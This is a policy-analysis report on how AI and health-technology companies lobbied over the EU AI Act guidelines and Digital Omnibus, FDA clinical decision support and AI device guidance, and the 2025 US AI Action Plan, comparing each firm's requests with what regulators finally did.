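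If the start-up can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the substitute threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, according to Freshfields, a law firm. That is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, still nearly eight times what the start-up used. For an original model with systemic risk, the substitute threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Even a company that exceeds the threshold for basic duties only has to document its own changes and the new data it used. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened".

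The rule makes life much easier for start-ups. It also helps the developers that supply them, since customers would be slower to fine-tune a model if doing so brought legal duties. Its weakness is that compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, since fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can fall far below the one-third threshold.

Microsoft answered the AI Office's draft guidelines point by point in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. Its requests are the best evidence of who wanted which line.

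| Issue | AI Office's draft, April 2025 | Microsoft's request | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of general capability | Compute only, for now | Compute, with tests of capability as an option | Compute, with other measures possible later |
| Threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, as in the Act | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Small change that takes a model past 10^25 | Could make the modifier responsible for systemic risk | Drop the rule | Modifiers have duties only if they use over a third of the original compute |
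| Accuracy of compute estimates | Within 5% | More flexibility | Within 30% |
| Open-source exemption | Very few limits on use | Standard licences such as MIT and Apache qualify; Llama 4's does not | Specific limits for safety are acceptable |

A desire to raise rivals' costs is a poor explanation for the request about systemic risk, because a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations would have exempted smaller competitors as well as Microsoft's own mid-sized models. Only the very largest models would have remained covered. Anthropic had suggested the same figure to NTIA in 2023, though for a register rather than for safety duties. Microsoft also had a good reason to object to the rule on small changes. Under that rule, a company that made a minor safety improvement to a model just under the threshold could have become responsible for systemic risk.

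The request about licences looks more strategic. Microsoft's definition would have exempted its own Phi models, which it had released under the MIT licence, but not Llama 4, a competitor's product. But the AI Office's draft already left little room for restrictive licences, and many open-source developers had long refused to call Llama open source. The exemption also matters only for models without systemic risk. Microsoft also asked that companies be free to agree by contract which of them is legally the provider when one hosts another's model. This would have suited Microsoft, whose cloud business sells access to other developers' models.

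Microsoft took part in a Brussels debate and also sent this paper to the German economy ministry. An entry on the *KI Verordnung* (2025) in Germany's public lobbying register shows that it did so on June 23, a month after the consultation had closed. A week later, the Commission presented a version of the guidelines to the member states. Consultation responses alone would not show this second route, which was open to any company with a staffed office in Berlin.

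### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and it took comments until March 11, 2026, according to the Frankfurt School's *Anhang zum Positionspapier* (2026). Companies had already made their main request. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to pause the Act's duties for two years for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were holding European companies back.

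AI companies got about half of what they asked for. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the duties for high-risk AI. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the duties now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, they start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment did not postpone the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

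In 2022 and 2023, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that put AI to high-risk uses. The result is nearly the reverse. Until the end of 2027, those companies are exempt from the high-risk duties, while model developers must comply with theirs. The developers still benefit indirectly, because a bank or hospital may be more willing to buy AI if it has fewer rules to meet.

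Campaigners blamed the delay on lobbying by large technology companies. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of adopting the companies' key messages in what they called an "unprecedented attack" on digital rights. The Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards, which companies needed in order to comply. Both accounts can be true, since the late standards gave the companies a much better argument for a pause they already wanted.

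Some independent evidence supports the companies' complaint about overlapping rules. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper based on interviews, found that companies struggled less with the AI Act itself than with its overlap with other EU laws on medical devices, machinery and financial services. A later start date gives companies more time to deal with those overlaps but does not remove them.

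## FDA guidance on which medical software is a device

In the United States, a medical software company's duties under FDA rules depend on whether the law treats its product as a medical device. A device maker must run a quality system and report serious malfunctions to the FDA, and it often needs the agency's clearance before selling the device. A company whose software is not a device has none of these duties.

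The FDA's guidance on the definition is not binding. Since 2017 the agency has published two drafts and three final versions, all under one docket (FDA-2017-D-6569), so readers can compare the wording at each stage with what companies had requested.

### The four criteria

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. This software helps doctors and other health professionals decide how to diagnose or treat a patient. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria from the Act, and a product must meet all of them to be exempt.

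A program for family doctors who treat high blood pressure might read the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results and latest blood pressure from the medical record. It would then list suitable drugs in order of preference and show the guideline behind each suggestion.

| Criterion, in plain words | Why the program meets it | A change that would make it a device |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors | A single blood pressure reading is not a pattern | Analyzing continuous readings from a wearable monitor |
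| It works with medical information about the patient or with sources such as guidelines and studies | Everything it reads has an accepted link to the treatment | Adding data with no such link, such as the patient's shopping history |
| It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing their judgment | The doctor gets a list of options | Sending the recommendations to the patient instead |
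| The professional can check the reasons and so does not rely mainly on the software | It shows the guideline, the patient data it used and any data that were missing | Hiding the reasons, or advising on an emergency that leaves no time to check them |

The fourth criterion is the hardest for AI products to meet. One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, that suggests follow-up care after a mammogram. The labeling explains what the program is for and who should use it, and the decision isn't urgent. The program is still a device because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it considered, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables mattered most.

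AI software can still be exempt from regulation as a device. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues a Second Draft Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019) explains that the test is whether a professional can independently confirm the recommendation, however complex or secret the algorithm is. A language model that points to a passage in a clinical guideline might meet this test even if nobody knows how the model found it.

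### From the first draft to the 2022 guidance

The FDA published its first draft guidance in December 2017. *Industry Raises Concerns with FDA Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Mulero, 2018) reports that companies that sell electronic record systems, including Epic, Cerner and athenahealth, objected to the draft's transparency standard. Athenahealth argued that a doctor needs to see the information behind a recommendation but the public does not. AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, wanted the standard to cover that information but not the algorithm. Both positions are sensible readings of the fourth criterion, and both also protect companies with proprietary data or algorithms, which would otherwise have had to choose between keeping them secret and qualifying for the exemption.

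The other main complaint was that the draft did not distinguish between low and high risk. GE Healthcare, which makes devices, and the Clinical Decision Support Coalition both asked for a risk-based approach. But Health IT Now, a coalition that promotes health software, thought the draft already had one.

The second draft, in September 2019, gave the critics much of what they wanted. The FDA said it would not enforce device requirements for software that informed the care of non-serious conditions, even if professionals could not check the basis for its recommendations. The comments were correspondingly mild. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (Brennan, 2020) reports that AdvaMed and an association of imaging companies both asked for a flowchart. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital system that also develops algorithms, wanted a clearer line between software that "informs" care and software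 that "drives" it. A flowchart would probably help small companies without regulatory lawyers most, so it is hard to see a strategy in asking for one.

The final guidance of September 2022 was much stricter than the 2019 draft. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) attributes its clarifications to comments on the draft, but *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, by the law firm Akin Gump, finds that it significantly narrowed the exemption. The FDA dropped the leniency for low-risk software and now treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation, calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease or supported an urgent decision. Since companies had commented on the looser draft, the credit the FDA gave to comments is a very misleading guide to whom they helped.

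That December, an association of 30 record-system vendors objected in a letter, which Fox describes in *EHR vendors ask FDA for revisions to clinical decision support software guidance*. The vendors said that alerts would be less helpful if each one had to offer several options, and that hospitals often write their own alerts, which leaves it unclear who must comply. They also pointed out that the government had required decision support in certified record systems since 2011. The FDA was therefore calling some functions devices after another federal office had told vendors to include them. The vendors asked whether they would have to remove these tools and whether there would be a transition period.

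In the same letter, the vendors asked the FDA to treat AI-based decision support as a separate category with its own guidance. The stricter treatment would then have applied to newer AI tools, many of them from start-ups, and not to the conventional alerts already in the vendors' products. The distinction has a technical basis, since conventional alerts are easier to inspect. The separate guidance would also have covered vendors that were adding AI to their own systems.

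In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance. The coalition argued that the agency was doing an "end run around" the Cures Act, according to *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that the coalition wanted software to be able to recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and did not want urgency alone to make software a device. A letter on the website of the Senate HELP Committee (2024), which handles health policy, also argued that the FDA was undermining useful tools.

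### The January 2026 revision

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its strict guidance, which had been in place for more than three years, with a less strict version. It reissued the new text on January 29 with a minor correction. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the old and new versions criterion by criterion.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | What companies had asked for | 2026 guidance |
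|---|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | A device | Both the coalition and the record-system vendors wanted to allow it | Still a device, but the FDA won't enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Urgent decisions | A device | The coalition said urgency alone should not decide | Still a device |
| Explaining the algorithm | Detailed disclosure, which developers found very hard to provide | AdvaMed wanted to disclose the underlying information, not the algorithm | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as the user needs |

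The FDA also eased its treatment of risk scores. In one of its examples, software predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a common blood test, and the agency won't enforce device requirements against it. If the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the agency still intends to oversee it as a device. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA doesn't say where the line falls between those two cases. *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), from another law firm, Covington, notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate" either.

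The companies got a promise that the FDA would not enforce the requirements, which is weaker than an exemption. The FDA still holds that software with a single recommendation fails the third criterion, and a future commissioner could start enforcing the requirements without asking Congress to change the law. If that happened, a large vendor could probably afford to seek clearance, but a start-up with one product might have to stop selling it.

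The FDA revised the guidance without first asking for comments, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency had received the industry's requests in 2022 and 2023, so the change of administration in January 2025 explains the timing better than the requests do. The requests may still have given the new leadership a ready list of changes.

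Daniel Morgan, a physician and AI researcher, thought the result was dangerous and warned in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, also wondered whether the agency had to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. Their doubts carry more weight because their clients stand to gain from the revision.

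### Who gains from a narrow definition

The theory of raising rivals' costs suggests that companies in this docket that have already paid for FDA clearance should want a wide definition of a device, so that their competitors have to pay too, while companies that have never dealt with the FDA should want a narrow one.

The record-system vendors fit the second half of the prediction. They want to add AI to software that hospitals already use, and RAPS quotes Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, warning that treating such tools as devices could "impede or even block" this. A narrow definition of a device helps them more than it helps most start-ups, because they can add features for existing customers, while a start-up has to persuade each hospital to connect its product to the records.

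The evidence supports the first half less well. FDAnews' *Coalition Challenges FDA’s Clinical Decision Software Guidance* reports that the coalition that petitioned against the 2022 guidance included regulated device makers as well as software developers that had traditionally escaped regulation. The statute's first criterion may explain why device makers joined. Under that criterion, software that analyzes scans or heart signals stays a device however the FDA reads the other three, so its makers remain protected from unregulated competitors. The dispute over the guidance was about software that reads text and test results, which many device makers also wanted to sell.

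Bayesian Health comes closer to fitting the prediction. It makes software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and MedTech Dive reports that the company found the 2022 guidance helpful. A company like this that is willing to seek clearance benefits if record-system vendors also need clearance for their built-in sepsis alerts. It also benefits from knowing the rules before it spends money on trials. The 2026 revision still treats sepsis alerts as devices, so any such advantage remains.

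An unclear definition can favor large companies more than either a wide or a narrow one. On the same day in January 2026, the FDA loosened separate guidance on "general wellness" products such as fitness watches. Apple, Garmin and Google had long sold watches with unregulated heart monitors, on a legal basis that Gonzalez and Newberger call "a little hazy". In their experience, smaller and more cautious companies asked the FDA about similar products and were told that theirs were devices. The new guidance lets wearables estimate blood pressure and other values if the maker offers them only for wellness and meets several conditions. This may help small companies catch up, though the largest ones would have wanted it too.

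### What OpenAI wants from the FDA

General AI companies joined this dispute late. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026), a policy blueprint published in April outside any docket, asks the FDA to preserve the Cures Act exemption, add examples of AI tools for professionals in low-risk settings, and clarify when AI systems are not subject to device regulation.

OpenAI's most distinctive request concerns products that are devices. The FDA usually reviews a device for a particular disease or medical specialty. OpenAI asks for a way to show that a general system is safe and effective without "exhaustive condition-by-condition submissions", provided the developer can limit the risk. If a general model could help diagnose 200 conditions, the usual approach might require its developer to produce evidence for each one, while a company with a single-purpose product would do so once. Granting the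 request would therefore remove a cost that is highest for companies like OpenAI. It would not raise anyone else's costs, but a specialist company that had paid for a full review of one condition could face a competitor that had obtained clearance for many conditions with much less evidence for each.

The argument has merit, since testing a general system one disease at a time may be impractical. But good average performance can hide poor performance on a rare disease, which a separate review would be more likely to reveal. To address this, OpenAI proposes combining representative test cases with monitoring after release.

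The decision-support exemption can't cover OpenAI's consumer products, because the FDA treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients as a device. The agency may still choose not to enforce the requirements. How it treats a product such as ChatGPT Health depends largely on what OpenAI says the product is for. *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom health law center, notes that OpenAI has carefully disclaimed certain uses but argues that the FDA could still claim authority over the product if one of its functions is meant for diagnosis or prevention. The blueprint meanwhile reports that three in five American adults had recently used AI for purposes such as understanding symptoms. David Blumenthal, a health policy expert, said of the company, "They're trying to have their cake and eat it too" (Advisory Board, 2026).

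### Approvals in hand and planned updates

In October 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai made the most open attempt to turn existing approvals into an advantage. Most radiology software reaches the market through a 510(k) notification, which shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from this step. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* gives the main condition, that the manufacturer must already have at least one clearance for a related product. The manufacturer would also have needed a plan for monitoring the software after release.

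A company with a clearance could have released new products at once, while a newcomer would have had to wait for its first review. The advantage would have ended once the newcomer received its own clearance. But the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 alone, and in such a crowded market, a head start of several months on each new product would have been valuable.

Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) warned that entirely new products could enter clinical use without review. The FDA rejected the petition on April 1, 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency had checked how experienced companies performed. In one product category, over several years, the FDA had put on hold every application it eventually cleared, each time partly because of problems with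 the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had a clearance for similar software. The regulator's own files provided unusually direct evidence against a company's request.

The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. In these plans, a company describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those updates without a new submission. For example, a company whose program finds lung nodules might plan to retrain it each year and release a new version only if it finds at least as many nodules in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms. If the company later wanted the program to find broken ribs, it would need a new review. Companies benefit from these plans by specifying their tests in advance, which a newcomer can do as well as an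 established manufacturer, although experience with earlier reviews must help.

### Quality systems and monitoring

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit when they seek approval for devices with AI. It drew 46 comments. *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) asked the agency to limit the guidance to deep learning, which uses large neural networks. They wanted simpler methods, such as decision trees, to stay under existing software guidance. Much of the draft's advice does concern problems typical of deep learning. But the change would also have spared manufacturers with older and simpler products from the new guidance, while start-ups that build on neural networks would have had to follow all of it.

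AdvaMed also complained that the draft did not fully acknowledge manufacturers' existing quality systems. It made this argument more forcefully later that year, when the FDA requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The request included no draft text and was open until December 1, 2025. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that AdvaMed, MDMA and the device maker Olympus wanted the agency to rely on existing quality rules. Olympus said manufacturers "already collect and assess real-world data", including device logs and complaints.

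The law already required every device maker to have a quality system, so these requests matched what the filers already did very closely and would not have burdened competitors. The companies were trying to avoid a new cost. MDMA went further and suggested that "locked" models, which don't change on their own after release, might need no monitoring. But a locked model can become less accurate if a hospital buys a different scanner or starts to treat different patients.

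A quality system that depends on complaints can also miss errors that doctors have no way of noticing. The FDA raised this problem when it rejected Harrison.ai's petition. The company had argued that radiologists would readily notice when software went wrong, but the FDA replied that a doctor often can't tell whether a suspicious finding on a mammogram is false without doing a biopsy. Existing complaint systems may therefore miss the failures that the FDA was asking about.

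Hospitals and doctors wanted manufacturers to do more monitoring. The American Hospital Association (2025) represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations. MedTech Dive reports that it asked for duties ranging from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk, and for accident reports that cover problems specific to AI. It argued, fairly, that small rural hospitals may lack the staff to do the work themselves. But it also asked the FDA to concentrate on diagnosis and treatment and leave out decision support and administrative tools. Hospitals often configure decision-support alerts themselves, as the record-system vendors had pointed out, so the association was asking for stricter rules mainly where its members would not have to carry them out. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, not surgeons, to do the monitoring.

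The patients who commented had less to gain commercially. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, asked the FDA to count harms that accident reports usually miss, such as extra appointments, delays and distress. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist who has a chronic illness, wanted companies to tell patients when AI affects their care and when a model changes. OpenAI took nearly the opposite view of disclosure by doctors, arguing in its blueprint that blanket requirements would tire patients with notices without informing them.

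The FDA reopened many of these questions in August 2026 with a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, several times as many as the 2025 request received. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the discussion paper's plan to rate a product by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It adds that "device" should not include software outside the statutory definition. The statute already excludes such software, so the request would change nothing by itself. But the Chamber's members include developers of general models as well as device makers, and the developers have the most to lose if the FDA reads the definition broadly. The Chamber had also discussed AI in health care with FDA officials at a roundtable in July, before the discussion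 paper came out.

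## The 2025 request for comments on the US AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked for comments on the government's whole AI policy, a much broader subject than that of the FDA and OMB consultations, which covered particular rules for particular products. President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, and three days later he ordered his advisers to produce an AI Action Plan within 180 days. In the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), OSTP listed about 20 topics, including chips, energy, intellectual property and export controls, and invited people to suggest "concrete AI policy actions" on any of them.

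The filings are harder to compare than those NTIA received because OSTP's request had no set questions. But OSTP limited each filing to 15 pages, so a company's choice of subjects is some evidence of its priorities. OSTP also required every filer to agree that the government could reuse its words "without attribution", so the White House could copy a company's proposal into the plan without naming the company.

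The comment period closed on March 15. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, removed duplicates and off-topic submissions and published the remaining 10,068 in April. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that also filed a comment, counted 755 from organizations. Nearly all the others came from individuals.

### Six worldviews

For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 filings closely and used a language model to classify the whole docket. The 45 came from 16 large technology companies, five smaller ones, four venture capital groups, six industry associations, three companies outside technology, and 11 universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. The researchers sorted commenters into six worldviews defined in their earlier work.

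| Worldview | Main priority | Companies with this view |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, growth and few rules | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fairness, documentation and accountability | Microsoft, IBM, Intel |
| Open AI innovator | Open models and shared data | Meta, IBM |
| Safety advocate | Preventing catastrophic harm | Anthropic, Intel |
| Public interest AI | Civil rights and public welfare | Very few |
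| National security hawk | Defense and competition with China | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft |

To choose a model for the full docket, the researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models agreed about 99% of the time on what kind of organization had filed and about 85% of the time on its worldview. They chose Gemini because it was cheaper, then refined its instructions and let it assign each comment up to two worldviews. Gemini discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, leaving 9,583.

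The 85% figure shows that the models were fairly consistent with each other, but both could have misread a comment in the same way. The researchers corrected a few errors by hand but do not report how often Gemini agreed with human readers. Their "civil society" group of 9,318 comments includes trade associations, banks and individuals, so the U.S. Chamber of Commerce is grouped with artists who want AI companies to stop using their work. One discarded comment offered no proposal but said that AI "has no place in the future of America". Discarding comments like it makes the public look slightly less hostile to AI than it was.

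The close reading is more useful for studying strategy, and its main finding is that the industry was far from unanimous. The venture capital firm True Ventures called mandatory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups", while IBM suggested voluntary ones and Anthropic wanted mandatory tests if there was evidence of serious danger. Workday, which sells human-resources software, supported NIST's risk framework and pointed out that it was the subject of NIST's first case study of industry adoption. Workday was therefore praising a standard it already met, although it wanted the standard to stay voluntary.

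Some commenters may not have reached the same position independently. The software company ServiceNow and Johnson & Johnson both asked for standards that were "voluntary—rather than compulsory", a phrase unusual enough to suggest a shared draft.

### What six companies stood to gain

The positions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic below come from their own filings: OpenAI (2025), Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) and Anthropic (2025). Those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon come from Carvão and colleagues and from PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*.

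| Company | Main requests | Commercial stake |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state laws on frontier models; fair use for AI training; help with data centers; more countries free to buy American chips | Trains on copyrighted work, needs far more computing power and sells worldwide |
| Google | Preemption of state frontier laws; fair use; "balanced" export controls | Develops frontier models and sells cloud computing abroad |
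| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls; federal testing of models; 50 gigawatts of new power | Buys chips and competes with Chinese developers |
| Meta | No export controls on open models; an executive order on fair use; preemption | Gives away the weights of its Llama models |
| Microsoft | A better electricity grid; public data for training; military use of American models | Planned to spend over $50 billion on US AI infrastructure in 2025 |
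| Amazon | Faster approval of nuclear power and transmission lines; government use of the cloud | Sells cloud computing, including a top-secret version for the government |

All of these companies except Meta emphasized energy. Anthropic expected training a single frontier model to take about five gigawatts by 2027, and asked for 50 gigawatts for the whole industry by then. OpenAI wanted tax credits, loans and government guarantees, arguing that newcomers struggle to build data centers in competition with established cloud companies. Stigler expected established firms to avoid subsidies like these, but OpenAI was still new to building data centers.

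Requests for energy put little direct burden on other AI companies, but they may burden people outside the industry. OpenAI asked the government to use the Defense Production Act to give data centers priority for turbines and transformers. A factory or a town that needed the same equipment would have had to wait longer.

### Preemption of state laws

OpenAI proposed that AI companies work voluntarily with an office in the Commerce Department, which would learn about their models' risks and abilities. In return, the companies would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged that preemption would need an act of Congress.

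OpenAI justified the proposal by citing 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. IAPP notes that some of these bills put no requirements on private companies. The only example OpenAI named was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it is a poor example of a law that would have hurt start-ups.

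Google asked the administration to support federal legislation that would preempt state laws, "especially for frontier AI development". Both companies were most specific about laws that would bind frontier developers and said less about state laws on uses such as hiring, which mainly affect their customers. Google also argued, much as it had in Europe, that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse a model.

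This looks more like what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture than an attempt to raise rivals' costs, because smaller developers would escape the same laws too. Investors in start-ups also wanted preemption. The General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm, said that different rules in each state were hardest on "startups with limited resources". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defended the states because their legislators had begun to address fairness questions that Congress had not.

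OpenAI supported federal licences in 2023 and voluntary federal standards in 2024. Its 2025 filing kept the voluntary standards and also asked for preemption of state laws. This changed the substance of its position as well as the wording, and the request went to an administration that had promised fewer rules. In OpenAI's defence, few states were considering laws on frontier AI in 2023. Anthropic did not ask for preemption, although preemption would have exempted it from the same laws.

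### Training on copyrighted works

Developers train models on huge amounts of text and images, much of it copyrighted. They argue that this is fair use, which allows some copying without permission under American copyright law. If courts disagree, developers may owe large sums for past training and need licences for future training.

OpenAI presented fair use as a matter of national security. It predicted that Chinese developers would use copyrighted data whatever the law said, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google made the more practical argument that fair use would let it avoid "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations with data holders". Meta asked President Trump to settle the question with an executive order.

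In Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, the journalist Casey Newton called it absurd to suggest that paying for data would immediately make the US lose the AI race to China. He also noted that OpenAI and Meta were using the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, to justify policies they had wanted before it became well known. Newton disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic and that he co-hosted a podcast at the *New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

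Anthropic's filing did not mention copyright, but Anthropic belonged to AI Progress, a coalition that also included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AI Progress (2025) asked the government to affirm that training on public works is fair use, reject compulsory licenses, and prohibit laws that force developers to disclose their datasets. Anyone who read only Anthropic's filing would have missed the company's stake in the dispute. Leaving copyright to the coalition may have been sensible given the page limit, but it also spared Anthropic from making an unpopular argument in its own name.

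A wish to raise rivals' costs does not explain these requests. Large developers could pay for licences more easily than start-ups, so a company trying to keep start-ups out might have supported compulsory payment. Writers, artists and publishers would lose from fair use. More than 400 people in the film industry, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, signed a letter saying that AI companies should negotiate licences like everyone else. According to IAPP, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright.

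### Chip export controls

Companies' interests conflicted most over chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration had published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none.

Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, mainly on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell to China within earlier limits. Anthropic explained that the H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for a model's initial training but excels at generating text. Developers need to generate a lot of text for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and having the results scored. A limit based mainly on the needs of initial training would therefore fail to cover a chip that had become valuable for building frontier models.

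Anthropic also worried about chip smuggling. Under the diffusion rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a license. Anthropic asked the government to lower that limit and give more money to the office that enforces export controls. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips.

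Nvidia is not among the 16 large technology companies whose filings Carvão and colleagues read, but it publicly opposed the diffusion rule, arguing that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls on China a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. Nvidia had a clear financial stake in the controls, and had already warned investors of losses of up to $5.5 billion in April, when the government began to require a licence for H20 sales.

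Anthropic's request fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than anything else in the docket. The controls would make computing more expensive for Chinese competitors, while Anthropic would pay nothing directly. This strategy is weaker in Salop and Scheffman's model when rivals have a good substitute, and Huang was predicting that Chinese chips would become one. TechTarget reports a related doubt from Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, whose filing cited DeepSeek's success as a sign that China could innovate despite the controls.

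But Anthropic had reasons other than profit. It thought that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners could arrive by late 2026 or 2027, which gave it good reason to care which governments got it first. It also wanted stricter limits on middle-tier countries, even though Google, one of its investors, wanted to sell cloud services there. Google complained that the diffusion rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers".

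OpenAI's position was between these two. It wanted to keep the tiers and possibly extend the controls on China to more chips, but move many countries into the top tier and remove their limits. Under its proposal, data centers in those countries might have to avoid Chinese equipment and Chinese models that threatened privacy or security. OpenAI had named DeepSeek as a security risk earlier in the filing, so this condition could have excluded a direct competitor from much of the world market. The security concern was reasonable, but OpenAI would have gained from the condition even if the danger was small.

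Meta objected to a different kind of control, possible limits on exporting model weights. Such limits would make open release impossible because anyone abroad can download a published model. Anthropic had asked for restrictions on "certain model weights" without saying whether it meant published ones. If it did, it was asking for a restriction that closed developers had avoided requesting in NTIA's 2024 docket.

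### Smaller requests with clearer targets

Some of the most self-serving requests were about government purchasing and banking, where they attracted less attention. OpenAI complained that FedRAMP, the security review for cloud services, took 12 to 18 months. It proposed a faster route for AI tools, whose possible criteria included US incorporation and "a first-party AI model that ranks in the top 20" on a recognized test. A start-up that built a safer or more useful product on someone else's model would fail the last criterion. A high test score is also weak evidence that a service protects government data, which is FedRAMP's purpose.

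Google asked the government to rely less on "insecure legacy vendors" and to act against anticompetitive licensing and bundling. It did not name a company, but Microsoft, whose office software is common in government, was a likely target. More competition might well benefit agencies, and it would also benefit Google's cloud business.

JPMorgan Chase said that existing banking rules were well suited to AI and, in the docket's plainest request of this kind, asked that nonbank financial companies meet the same standards. A good argument for this is that borrowers deserve the same protection from either kind of lender. The change would also have imposed on the bank's newer competitors many costs that the bank already paid.

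### The July 2025 plan

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, along with three executive orders. The plan contains more than 90 actions, according to the White House (2025). It is only advisory, but the orders bind federal agencies.

| What companies asked for | What the White House did |
|---|---|
| Preemption of state laws (OpenAI, Google, Meta) | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money |
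| Fair use for training (OpenAI, Google, Meta) | Left copyright out of the plan, though Trump supported flexible fair use in a speech |
| More power and faster permits (most large companies) | Devoted one of the plan's three parts to infrastructure and issued an order on data center permits |
| Tighter chip controls (Anthropic) | Called for stronger enforcement and new limits on parts for chipmaking, but no ban on the H20 |
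| Easier exports to friendly countries (OpenAI, Google) | Issued an order promoting exports of American AI |
| Freedom to release open models (Meta) | Encouraged open models and left the decision to developers |
| Federal testing for security risks (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI) | Planned more evaluations but did not make developers take part |
| No special purchasing rules for AI (Google) | Issued an order against "woke AI" that set new terms for language models |

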